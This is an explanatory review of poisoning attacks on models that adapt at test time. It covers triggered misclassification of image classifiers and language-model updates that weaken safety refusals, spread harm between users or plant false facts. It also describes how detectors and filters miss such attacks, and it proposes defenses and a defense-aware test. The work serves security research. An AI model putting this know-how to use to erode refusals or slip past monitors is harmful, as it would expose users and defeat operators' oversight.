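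That would be hard to spot in a single batch of 200, where chance alone produces an average divergence of about 0.02. An operator would need to pool predictions from several batches and know what the class shares should have been. Researchers get those expected shares, q, by running the same images without the attack, but an operator can only compare with past traffic, where the mix of classes may change for reasons unrelated to an attack.

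The adaptation loss is another possible signal of poisoning. Cong and colleagues found that TTT's loss on the rotation task was concentrated near 0.0 for benign images and near 1.5 for TePA's poisoned images. But benign images with corruptions also had higher losses than clear ones. A detection threshold set on clear images might therefore flag benign images corrupted by fog, for example, just when adaptation is most useful.

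An operator who can label a small set of images can check for damage more directly. Cong and colleagues used 1,000 fixed images to measure TePA's damage, and a service could periodically test its model on a similar set, then restore the weights. Clear photographs would be enough to give a warning but would understate the harm. When a fifth of TENT's stream was poisoned, accuracy fell by 2.90 percentage points on clear images, 4.90 on foggy ones and 11.60 on low-contrast ones.

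The timing of the check also matters, because a check made after enough benign traffic could miss an attack that had already harmed many users. With DUA, which keeps a running average of the statistics, accuracy on blurred images was 44.43% after 500 benign images followed by 500 poisoned ones, but 66.17% when the poisoned images came first. To reveal an instant attack, the test images would also have to share a batch with malicious images and resemble the attack's victims.

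### Misclassifying only images with a trigger

In Nguyen and Nguyen's 2026 attack, the attacker chooses a trigger, such as a patterned patch, and a target label. If a victim's image contains the trigger and is in the same batch as the attacker's images, the model is meant to give it the target label, whatever the image shows. Predictions for images without the trigger are meant to stay much the same.

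This grey-box attacker, who doesn't know the TTA method, prepares the malicious images on a copy of the original model, using their own photographs as stand-ins for the victims' and bystanders' images. The malicious images shift the shared batch statistics so that the trigger pushes an image toward the target class.

DIA's stealthier version changed the label of one chosen image and barely affected the others, so Nguyen and Nguyen understate it when they classify earlier targeted attacks as aimed at whole classes. But DIA's attacker had to see the victim's image, whereas Nguyen and Nguyen's attacker only needs to know that the image will carry the trigger.

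They tested five TTA methods with two visible triggers, a patch pattern in the corners of the image and a wave pattern across all of it. Across these, the attack success rate averaged 88% on CIFAR-10-C, 83% on CIFAR-100-C and 94% on ImageNet-C. Without an attack, the model gave triggered images the target label less than 4% of the time. An almost invisible trigger that slightly warps the image produced success rates between 80.80% and 99.68%.

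### How normal do the predictions look?

Besides the class shares, Nguyen and Nguyen used two monitoring measures, both computed on images without the trigger and compared with a run without the attack:

- **Entropy distribution drift (EDD)** is the distance between the two distributions of prediction entropy, meaning the average amount by which the values in one would have to move to match the other.
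- **Augmentation disagreement inconsistency (ADI)** is the change in how often the model gives an image and an altered copy of it different labels.

The next table shows the results on CIFAR-10-C, with success rates averaged over the TTA methods and triggers. Nguyen and Nguyen adapted the two older attacks to target triggered images.

| Attack | Attack success rate | EDD | ADI |
|---|---|---|---|
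| RTTDP, adapted | 35% | 0.16 | 18.08 |
| FCA, adapted | 55% | 0.60 | 28.06 |
| Trigger-based attack | 88% | 0.23 | 21.14 |

The class shares diverged from normal by only 0.006, at most a fifth of FCA's divergence. An operator could hardly notice that in one batch, but might notice it over ten or more if the normal shares were known and stable, because every redirected image adds one to the target class's count.

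The other two measures give less support to the claim that predictions stay close to normal. If ADI is in percentage points, as its values suggest, the attack changed the rate of disagreement by about 21 points, a large effect. The attacker's effort to stay hidden made little difference to either measure. Nguyen and Nguyen also ran versions of the attack that gave more or less weight to staying hidden, using the wave trigger on CIFAR-10-C.

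| Version of the attack | Attack success rate | EDD | ADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt to stay hidden | 87.43% | 0.245 | 20.12 |
| Both aims simply added together | 37.65% | 0.078 | 5.81 |
| Priority to success (the final attack) | 91.03% | 0.225 | 20.19 |

The final attack was less conspicuous in the class shares than the version that ignored monitoring, but barely less conspicuous on EDD and no less on ADI. The two aims conflicted at 99.9% of the steps in the search, so an attacker who had to keep EDD and ADI low would probably lose much of the attack's success. Monitoring could therefore be useful even if the attacker knew about it. Its usefulness depends on how much these measures vary from day to day without an attack, because people will soon ignore frequent false alarms.

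Nguyen and Nguyen acknowledge that other monitors, such as detectors of gradual drift or of unusual features inside the network, might perform differently.

### Four defenses against the triggered attack

The attack success rates below are for the wave trigger, except for trigger purification, which they tested with the patch.

| Defense | Undefended TENT | With the defense | Did the attack allow for the defense? |
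|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy filters in EATA and SAR | 89.59% | 90.21% and 95.90% | No |
| MedBN with TENT | 89.59% | 78.03% | No |
| Averaged weights in CoTTA | 89.59% | 13.60%, or 41.44% with altered malicious images | Only through the alterations |
| Trigger purification with TENT | 79.28% | 51.54% | No |

Entropy filters failed because the malicious images had even lower entropy than the benign ones. Rejecting the malicious images would not have stopped the attack anyway, because an image affects the batch statistics before the filter rejects it.

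MedBN lowered the success rate by only 5 to 16 percentage points across the five methods and two triggers, so images designed to shift the batch means also shifted the medians. Park and colleagues' evaluation lacked this transfer test. The result shows that a median alone can't be relied on to stop attacks through the batch statistics, though it doesn't measure MedBN's effect on DIA.

CoTTA gave by far the best protection. Nguyen and Nguyen credit its slow averaging of the weights, but their test doesn't separate the effect of averaging from that of CoTTA's other parts. When they blurred, cropped or flipped the malicious images, the attack's success rate tripled. This suggests CoTTA's checks on altered copies may have contributed as much as the averaging. The attacker still didn't optimize against CoTTA, so 41.44% is not an upper limit on the attack's success rate.

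Trigger purification tries to remove the trigger from incoming images. It was originally a defense against backdoors, which an attacker plants in a model during training. A patch trigger is probably easy to remove because it covers only part of the image. A wave or a slight warp covers the whole image, so the service has no small region to cut out or repair.

All four results therefore come from transferring the attack to a defended model, without a search that accounted for the defense. They are good evidence that the filters and MedBN are inadequate against this attack, but much weaker evidence that the apparent protection from CoTTA and purification is real.

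### What the triggered attack requires

The attacker's images must share a batch with the victim's, and by default they made up half of it. The attack's average success rate was about 60% when their share varied evenly between 10% and 50%, and about 38% when most batches were near the lower end of that range. An operator can make the attack harder by spreading each user's inputs over many batches, so that no user fills a large part of one. An attacker with many accounts could get around this, but would need to send a large share of the service's total traffic.

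The trigger also has to appear in the victim's image, but the attacker can't edit what other users submit. They could put a sticker on an object that a camera will photograph, or place a mark in content that a victim's application will process. An attacker who can do neither can't choose which images the attack affects.

The results also depend on the network. With a ResNet-50 instead of a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10-C, the wave trigger's success rate fell from 89.59% to 72.66% against TENT, and from 91.15% to 40.63% against DeYO. All five methods in the main tests adapt networks with batch normalization. If a network shared no statistics between images, the attacker would have to change its predictions by influencing its weights, which these images weren't designed to do.

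## Language models that update on their inputs

Most language models normalize each token (a word or part of a word) separately, so, like most vision transformers, they have no shared batch statistics for an attacker to corrupt. An attacker can still corrupt the model's weights if the service updates them on what users type. Research on this is newer and less extensive than the work on image classifiers, and most of it concerns a different harm, that the model may stop refusing dangerous requests.

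### Three ways to update a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its usual training loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The next token in the text serves as the label, so a service can keep training the model on any text it receives. Researchers call this test-time training or test-time learning, and use these names for three different designs.

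In the first design, the weights change while the model reads one sequence, and the next sequence starts from the original values. These are called fast weights, and they serve as memory. An ordinary transformer compares each new token with all earlier ones, which gets slow in a long document. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, limit the comparison to the last 8,000 or so tokens and store what came before in the weights. After each block of about 1,000 tokens, the model takes the step

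W ← W − η · (average gradient of the next-token loss over the block)

so a document of 128,000 tokens causes about 128 updates. Only some of the network changes, namely the layers that process each token separately (MLP layers) in the last quarter of its blocks. The developers trained the starting weights by simulating these updates and minimizing the loss during them. At 128,000 tokens, their model with 3 billion parameters ran 2.7 times faster than one that compares all tokens, and it used the longer context about as well. Earlier versions, known as test-time-training layers, give each layer its own loss:

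‖g(k; W) − v‖²

where k and v are two different summaries of the same token, and the small model g learns to predict one from the other.

The second design updates an adapter on a stream of prompts. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, call their method TLM. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, W + BA. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, the adapter has about 131,000 numbers and W has 16.8 million. TLM lowers the perplexity of the prompts themselves:

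P = exp(−average of log p over the prompt's tokens)

A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Hu and colleagues found that a model that gets better at predicting the questions in a field usually gets better at predicting the answers too. The online version of TLM updates the adapter once every 100 prompts. On geography questions, this raised Llama3-8B's score for overlap with a reference answer from 0.245 to 0.279.

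The third design is test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TTRL*. The model produces 64 answers to a question, and the most common one becomes the pseudo-label. Answers that match it get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, and the update makes the rewarded answers more likely. The method goes through the whole set of questions from 10 times for a large benchmark to 80 times for a small one, so it is closer to a retraining job than to a live service. It raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 12.9% to 40.2%.

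| Design | What changes | Loss or reward | How long it lasts | Do users share it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast weights, Tandon and colleagues | MLP layers in the last quarter of the blocks | Next-token loss on the sequence | Until the sequence ends | No |
| TLM, Hu and colleagues | A LoRA adapter | Perplexity of incoming prompts | Until the operator removes the adapter | Only if the operator keeps one adapter for everyone |
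| TTRL, Zuo and colleagues | The model's weights | Agreement with the majority answer | Until the operator restores the weights | Yes, if they use the updated model |

It is hard to tell how widely public services use test-time training. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) write in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* that no provider offered a dedicated interface for it, so they used a commercial fine-tuning service instead. Slower updates on user data are an established practice, and Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM Hypnosis* that providers periodically retrain their models on users' feedback.

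### Updates that weaken refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Studies of test-time training measure how often a model fulfills such requests anyway, which can be called its compliance rate. (The studies call it the attack success rate, a term that means something else for image classifiers.)

Antonelli and colleagues studied a service that updates the model for one request, answers, and then discards the update. A few training steps on the request alone raised the average compliance rate from 4% to 17%, counting a request as fulfilled if any of ten answers was harmful. The effect varied with the model and the number of steps. For Qwen3-8B with a LoRA adapter, the rate was 16% after one step and 2% after five, and two larger models hardly changed. When the attacker could also supply five training examples, the average reached 95%. A model with 120 billion parameters,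 updated through the fine-tuning service, complied with every request. However, supplying training examples requires much more access than a chat window gives.

Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, assume the attacker can only chat with the model. The service they test updates a LoRA adapter with TLM's rule after each of the user's messages and deletes the adapter when the conversation ends. The attacker sends eleven messages that lead gradually to a harmful request, then makes the request. For each of 100 harmful requests, Feng and colleagues ran the conversation twice with the same user messages, once with updates and once without.

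| Model | One answer, no updates | One answer, with updates | Any of ten, no updates | Any of ten, with updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 72% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 31% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13% | 23% | 19% | 43% |

For the two Qwen models, most of the rise in compliance came from the conversation and the rest from the updates. For the other two, the updates more than doubled the compliance rate over ten answers. With 100 requests, Gemma's 10-point rise for a single answer is close to what chance could produce, but all four models changed in the same direction on every measure.

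The increase depended on what text the adapter learned from. When Feng and colleagues kept the attack messages in the conversation but updated the adapter on either harmless text on the same topic or harmful text on a different one, most of the increase disappeared. They multiplied the adapter's output by 64, where a factor of 1 or 2 is common, so their updates were probably stronger than many services would allow.

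### Harm that passes between users

In both of those studies, the attacker gets a forbidden answer and no other user is affected. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) study a threat closer to the one in image research. They ran TTRL on competition mathematics questions mixed with other prompts, adding 60 prompts for every 100 questions. The questions and the added prompts are connected only through the model's weights, so a drop in mathematics accuracy shows that harm has spread from one kind of input to another.

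| Model | Accuracy, unadapted | TTRL, mathematics only | With jailbreak prompts | With harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 10.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.0% | 37.7% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| Llama3.2-1B | 6.2% | 10.8% | 6.1% | 6.2% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 22.0% | 31.5% | 18.1% | 16.9% |
| Llama3-8B | 6.5% | 14.0% | 9.0% | 9.5% |

Mixing the mathematics questions with jailbreak prompts, which are written to get a model to comply with a harmful request, removed some or all of TTRL's benefit. Llama3.2-3B ended up less accurate than it was before adapting. Part of the loss may have occurred because the model saw the mathematics questions less often. The mixed runs lasted 350 steps instead of 250, but they would have needed 400 to show the model those questions as often. This shortfall can't explain why Llama3.2-3B did worse than the unadapted model.

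Most models already refused most of the jailbreak prompts, so refusal was the majority response and TTRL reinforced it. Qwen2.5-1.5B's compliance rate on one collection of jailbreaks fell from 22% to 10%. On another collection, where it already complied 82% of the time, the rate rose to 94%. Training on harmless instructions instead rewarded the models for complying, and Llama3.2-3B's compliance rate rose from 4% to 20%. Changes of a few points mean little in these results, because the starting rate for Llama3.2-1B on one collection is 20% in one of the paper's tables and 6% in another.

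Khattar and colleagues then adapted Llama3-8B only on prompts that each combined a harmful request with a mathematics question. Its compliance rate on a separate collection of jailbreaks rose from about 1% to 45%, while its mathematics accuracy fell to 3.3%. With combined prompts built from a different collection, its compliance rose for 100 steps and then returned to normal.

Hillel and colleagues tested most directly whether one user can corrupt the model for others, although they studied periodic retraining, not test-time adaptation. Their attacker is an ordinary user who writes prompts and votes on the answers, and the provider later trains the shared model on everyone's votes. This attack planted false facts and insecure programming habits in a 7-billion-parameter model. To find out how much such training can change a model, they also inserted 200 poisoned examples directly into a training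 set of 2,000. The model then preferred the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice trials.

### A median over users

MedBN has no direct counterpart in language models, which have no batch mean to replace. Many use root-mean-square (RMS) normalization,

z′ = γ · z / √(average of z² over the token's features + ε)

in which every value comes from the same token.

A shared adapter does average over users at one point, when it combines their gradients. The nearest counterpart of MedBN would therefore compute a separate update u for each user and combine these robustly, either with a median for each parameter or with a clipped mean:

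(1/n) · Σ u · min(1, c/‖u‖)

The clipped mean shortens any update longer than c to length c, so each of the n users can move the adapter by at most c/n per step. An attacker with 5 of 100 accounts can move it by up to 0.05c per step. Small moves in one direction still add up, as Baruch and colleagues found in distributed learning, and after 200 steps the total could reach 10c.

A median limits extreme updates more strictly, but it can discard what the adapter is supposed to learn. Suppose 30 of 100 users ask medical questions, and their updates move some parameter by 1 while everyone else's leave it at 0. The mean is 0.3 and the median is 0, so the adapter would never learn the medical vocabulary. The users of a chat service rarely all need the same change, whereas in an image classifier, snow affects nearly every picture in the batch.

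Both methods need many independent users. An attacker with enough fake accounts can outvote the rest, and an adapter that serves one conversation has only one user, so there is nothing to take a median over. The service also has to compute a gradient for each user instead of one for the whole batch. None of the attacks on language models described above was tested against this kind of defense, so its value here is inferred from work on image classifiers and distributed learning.

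### Filters that prefer surprising text

EATA learns only from images on which the model is fairly certain. TLM also selects its inputs, but it skips the text that the model already predicts well and gives the rest a weight of

0.1 · P/P₀

where P is the prompt's perplexity and the threshold P₀ is e³, or about 20. Hu and colleagues found that surprising text taught the model more, and that very predictable text could make it worse. The two filters aren't exact opposites, because EATA measures the model's uncertainty about its own answer and TLM measures its surprise at what the user wrote. For an attacker, though, the difference is large, because almost any unusual text gets past TLM, and the stranger it is, the more it counts.

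The weight has no upper limit. If 99 users each send a prompt with a perplexity of 30 and one user sends a prompt with a perplexity of 3,000, that one prompt has a weight of 14.9, while the other 99 have a combined weight of 14.8. One user would therefore supply half of the total weight in an update that pools all 100 prompts. An operator could cap the weight, but this would also reduce learning from prompts with rare technical terms, which raise perplexity too.

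A cap probably wouldn't stop the attack by Feng and colleagues, which uses messages in ordinary language. They ran it with and without TLM's threshold, and the compliance rates differed by at most 4 points, even though removing the threshold makes each prompt's weight about 20 times larger. Their optimizer, AdamW, divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so a factor that applies to every prompt mostly cancels out.

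Using EATA's filter instead would not work either. When Hu and colleagues applied image methods to language models, with no attacker involved, Llama3-8B's score on finance questions fell from 0.233 to 0.126 with EATA and to 0.037 with TENT. Most scores, though not all, were below the unadapted model's.

A filter that reads the content did much better. Feng and colleagues screened incoming messages with Qwen3Guard, a model trained to recognize unsafe text, and it flagged every attack conversation before the final request. The attack was not designed to avoid the screen, so this result does not show whether the screen would stop an attacker who knows about it. But hiding the harmful content may make the attack much weaker. Feng and colleagues also tried two jailbreaks that keep their earlier messages free of openly harmful requests, and the updates did not consistently help them. An attack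 optimized both to pass the screen and to move the adapter would settle the question.

Screening prompts has two advantages over filtering images. A rejected prompt has no effect on other users, whereas an image that EATA rejects has already disturbed the batch statistics. The service can also answer a prompt without learning from it, so wrongly rejecting a prompt only slightly reduces adaptation. An operator can therefore screen prompts much more strictly for learning than for answering.

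In TTRL, the equivalent of a confidence filter is a rule about which majority answers to accept. Khattar and colleagues gave a reward only when the majority answer was a number, which kept plain jailbreak prompts from affecting Qwen2.5-0.5B. The rule failed against the combined prompts because their mathematics half produced a number. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) treats an answer as correct only if it meets a stricter standard of agreement. This removes weak majorities, but 60 of 64 answers can still agree on something false. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the model's own answers generally can't reveal such an error and that outside information is needed.

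### Anchors and limits on the adapter

The usual anchor for a language model is a penalty on changes in its predictions. The service adds to the loss

β · Σ p₀ · log(p₀/p)

where p₀ is the original model's probability for a next token, p is the updated model's, and the sum runs over all tokens. Khattar and colleagues ran TTRL with β at zero, so their results describe a model without this anchor. Hillel and colleagues provide some evidence on what an anchor can do, because both of their training methods compare the model with a fixed reference copy. The poisoning worked under both. A penalty of ordinary strength evidently isn't enough, though a larger one might be.

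The penalty's effect also depends on which text the service uses to compute it. The model seldom has a reason to refuse users' everyday prompts, so a penalty computed on them barely changes when the model stops refusing harmful requests. An operator could instead compute it on a private set of harmful requests, which would directly preserve the refusals. That seems to me the most promising way to adapt an anchor, but it needs testing against an attacker whose topic the private set doesn't cover.

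Another way to keep the model close to its original state is to use a small adapter. Hu and colleagues found that LoRA preserved a model's general mathematical ability better than updating all the weights. This protects against accidental forgetting, but limiting the adapter's size seems to be a weak defense against deliberate harm. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that poisoned training data can reliably plant a hidden trigger in a LoRA adapter. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) measured how compliant a model with no special protection became after harmful fine-tuning at different ranks and learning rates.

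| Adapter rank | Learning rate | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.00001 | 1.3% |
| 128 | 0.00001 | 8.9% |
| 32 | 0.00005 | 67.5% |

Quadrupling the adapter's rank added about 8 points to the compliance rate, while raising the learning rate fivefold added 66. An operator who wants to limit harm should therefore consider the learning rate before the rank. TLM also uses the higher learning rate in this table for its domain questions, but a stream of prompts differs too much from a fine-tuning attack to expect the same compliance rate.

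The same experiments tested starting models already trained to resist harmful fine-tuning. With a rank of 32 and the higher learning rate, the paper's own method lowered the compliance rate only from 67.5% to 61.0%. An earlier method, Vaccine, raised it to 78.7%.

Averaging the weights as slowly as CoTTA does would limit an attack within a conversation, but it would also prevent adaptation, because the average would hardly change in eleven updates. An adapter shared by thousands of users would receive enough updates for the average to adapt to the input stream, but also enough for a patient attacker to shift it.

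### Discarding the weights after each session

Resets are easier for language models than for image classifiers. The operator can delete a LoRA adapter and get the original model back exactly. Fast weights return to their starting values for every sequence. Tandon and colleagues trained those values to serve as a starting point, so their model, unlike one adapted with TENT, doesn't depend on what it learned from earlier users.

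Discarding the updated weights after each session prevents one user's inputs from affecting another user's answers, provided that a session is one user's conversation. If a whole company shares an assistant whose session lasts for weeks, colleagues can still affect each other's answers until the session ends and the weights are reset.

The update can still do harm within a session. Feng and colleagues deleted the adapter after every conversation, and Antonelli and colleagues discarded the update after every request, but compliance rose in both cases. The user was the attacker in these tests. A more worrying case is a user who asks the model to read a malicious document that somebody else wrote. With fast weights, a document of 8,000 tokens would cause about eight updates to the weights the model uses to answer the user's next question.

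Removing the document from the conversation wouldn't remove its effect. Once the model can no longer attend to the document, whatever remains of it is in the weights. To remove that, the service would have to restore a copy of the weights saved before the document and process all the later text again. Tandon and colleagues also add a second MLP layer that never changes to each updated block, to preserve the model's original knowledge. This keeps some of the source model in place but doesn't limit what the changing layer can add.

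The closest evidence on malicious documents comes from Mamba, a type of language model that compresses its input into a running state. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) found that short passages could overwrite this state, leaving the model with trouble retrieving earlier information even when instructed to ignore the passage. Similar text also made Jamba-1.7-Mini, which combines Mamba layers with ordinary attention, more vulnerable to prompt injection. Fast weights also store information from earlier input, so they may have the same weakness. But they are updated by gradient steps on a prediction loss, which the Mamba experiments didn't test.

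### Monitoring the updated model

A service can compare the model before and after an update without looking at what the user sent. Antonelli and colleagues keep a private set of 100 harmful questions, each with the beginning of a compliant answer. For each pair, they compute the drop D in the answer's perplexity, and they flag the update if

d = (average of D) / (standard deviation of D)

exceeds a threshold, which they set between 0.56 and 0.91 depending on the model. In their tests, the detector caught every harmful update and flagged at most 2% of harmless ones. They acknowledge that an attacker who learned or guessed the private set could probably evade it, and they left that test to later work.

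Feng and colleagues then ran the detector against their own attack on Qwen3-8B, and it missed every successful attempt. The attack hadn't been adjusted to the detector, so a monitor calibrated on one attack can miss another even when the attacker doesn't try to evade it. The formula may explain why. If an update lowers the perplexity for only one of the 100 questions, d is 0.1 regardless of the size of the drop. In Feng and colleagues' attack, the messages stay on the topic of the final request, and updates on harmful text about other topics added little. Such a narrow change could easily disappear in an average over 100 unrelated questions.

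An operator could look at the largest drops as well as the average. Having the updated model answer the private questions and counting the refusals takes more computation, but it more directly measures what the operator cares about.

### Why average loss can miss a loss of refusals

Operators commonly judge an update by the average loss on a set of test prompts. Suppose the set has 1,000 prompts with 200-token reference answers, and 10 of the prompts are harmful requests that the model should refuse. Whether the model refuses depends largely on how its answer begins. Suppose the update lowers the probability of the refusal's first token from 98% to 2%, but the rest of the refusal stays as predictable as before once it has begun. The loss on the first token then rises from 0.02 to 3.91.

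Averaged over all 200,000 tokens, the increase in loss from the ten requests is about 0.0002 per token. If the update also lowers the loss on the other answers by 0.01 per token, the average loss falls, and the model looks better to the operator even though it has almost stopped refusing.

General benchmarks can also miss the poisoning. When Hillel and colleagues inserted poisoned examples directly, the model's score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, although the model had adopted the false claims. The adaptation loss doesn't reveal an attack through TLM either, because the attack works by lowering the perplexity of the attacker's prompts, so the loss falls as it would in successful adaptation.

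### A defense-aware test for a shared adapter

None of these studies measures what happens to other users when an attacker poisons an adapter that updates on everyone's prompts as they arrive. A test could use TLM's online setting, with one update per 100 prompts and a reset after, for example, every 10,000 prompts.

1. Run the same stream of harmless prompts through a fixed model and through an updating one, to measure what adaptation is worth without an attack.
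2. Replace some of the prompts with malicious ones from separate accounts, and vary their share, for example from 0.1% to 10%.
3. Use attackers who know the defense. One should raise the perplexity of the prompts to exploit the weighting, one should optimize them to pass the content screen, and one should send them right after each reset. Include the attack that ignores the defense too, and report the worst result.
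4. Continue for at least five resets, or 50,000 prompts, and measure just before each one.
5. At each of these points, save a copy of the model and test it on prompts from users who sent nothing malicious.

Tests need to vary the number of malicious prompts separately from their share of the stream. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 malicious documents compromised models of very different sizes during their original training, even though the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The number will be different for an adapter, but the finding suggests that adding harmless prompts to the stream may not weaken an attack as much as the attacker's falling share implies. The number also determines whether resets stop an attack. If the operator resets the adapter every 10,000 prompts, an attacker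 with 1% of the stream gets in only 100 prompts between resets. An attacker who needs 250 would fail, but the same share would be enough if the operator reset only every 30,000 prompts.

Evaluations need to score separately how accurately the model answers other users, how often it refuses harmful requests, and how often it wrongly refuses harmless ones. The last score matters because an attacker may want to make the service useless, and Khattar and colleagues found that TTRL can reinforce refusals very easily. The harmful requests should cover many topics, each scored separately, since an attack on one topic may not affect the others.

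Results also depend on how many answers are tested per request and how they are judged. In Feng and colleagues' test, updates raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance rate by 16 points for a single answer and by 31 points over ten, so testing one answer per request would have missed about half of the increase. Updates can also produce gibberish that begins like a compliant answer. Antonelli and colleagues collected 50 such outputs, and their judge model classified all of them as harmful. Adding a second check for whether an answer makes sense corrected this.

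A test needs about 1,100 harmful requests in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a small rise in compliance, such as from 2% to 4%, at the usual 5% significance level. The studies above used 50 or 100, which is enough to find the large effects they report but not to show that a defended model refuses as reliably as the original. An operator would need to know that before letting the model learn from the public.
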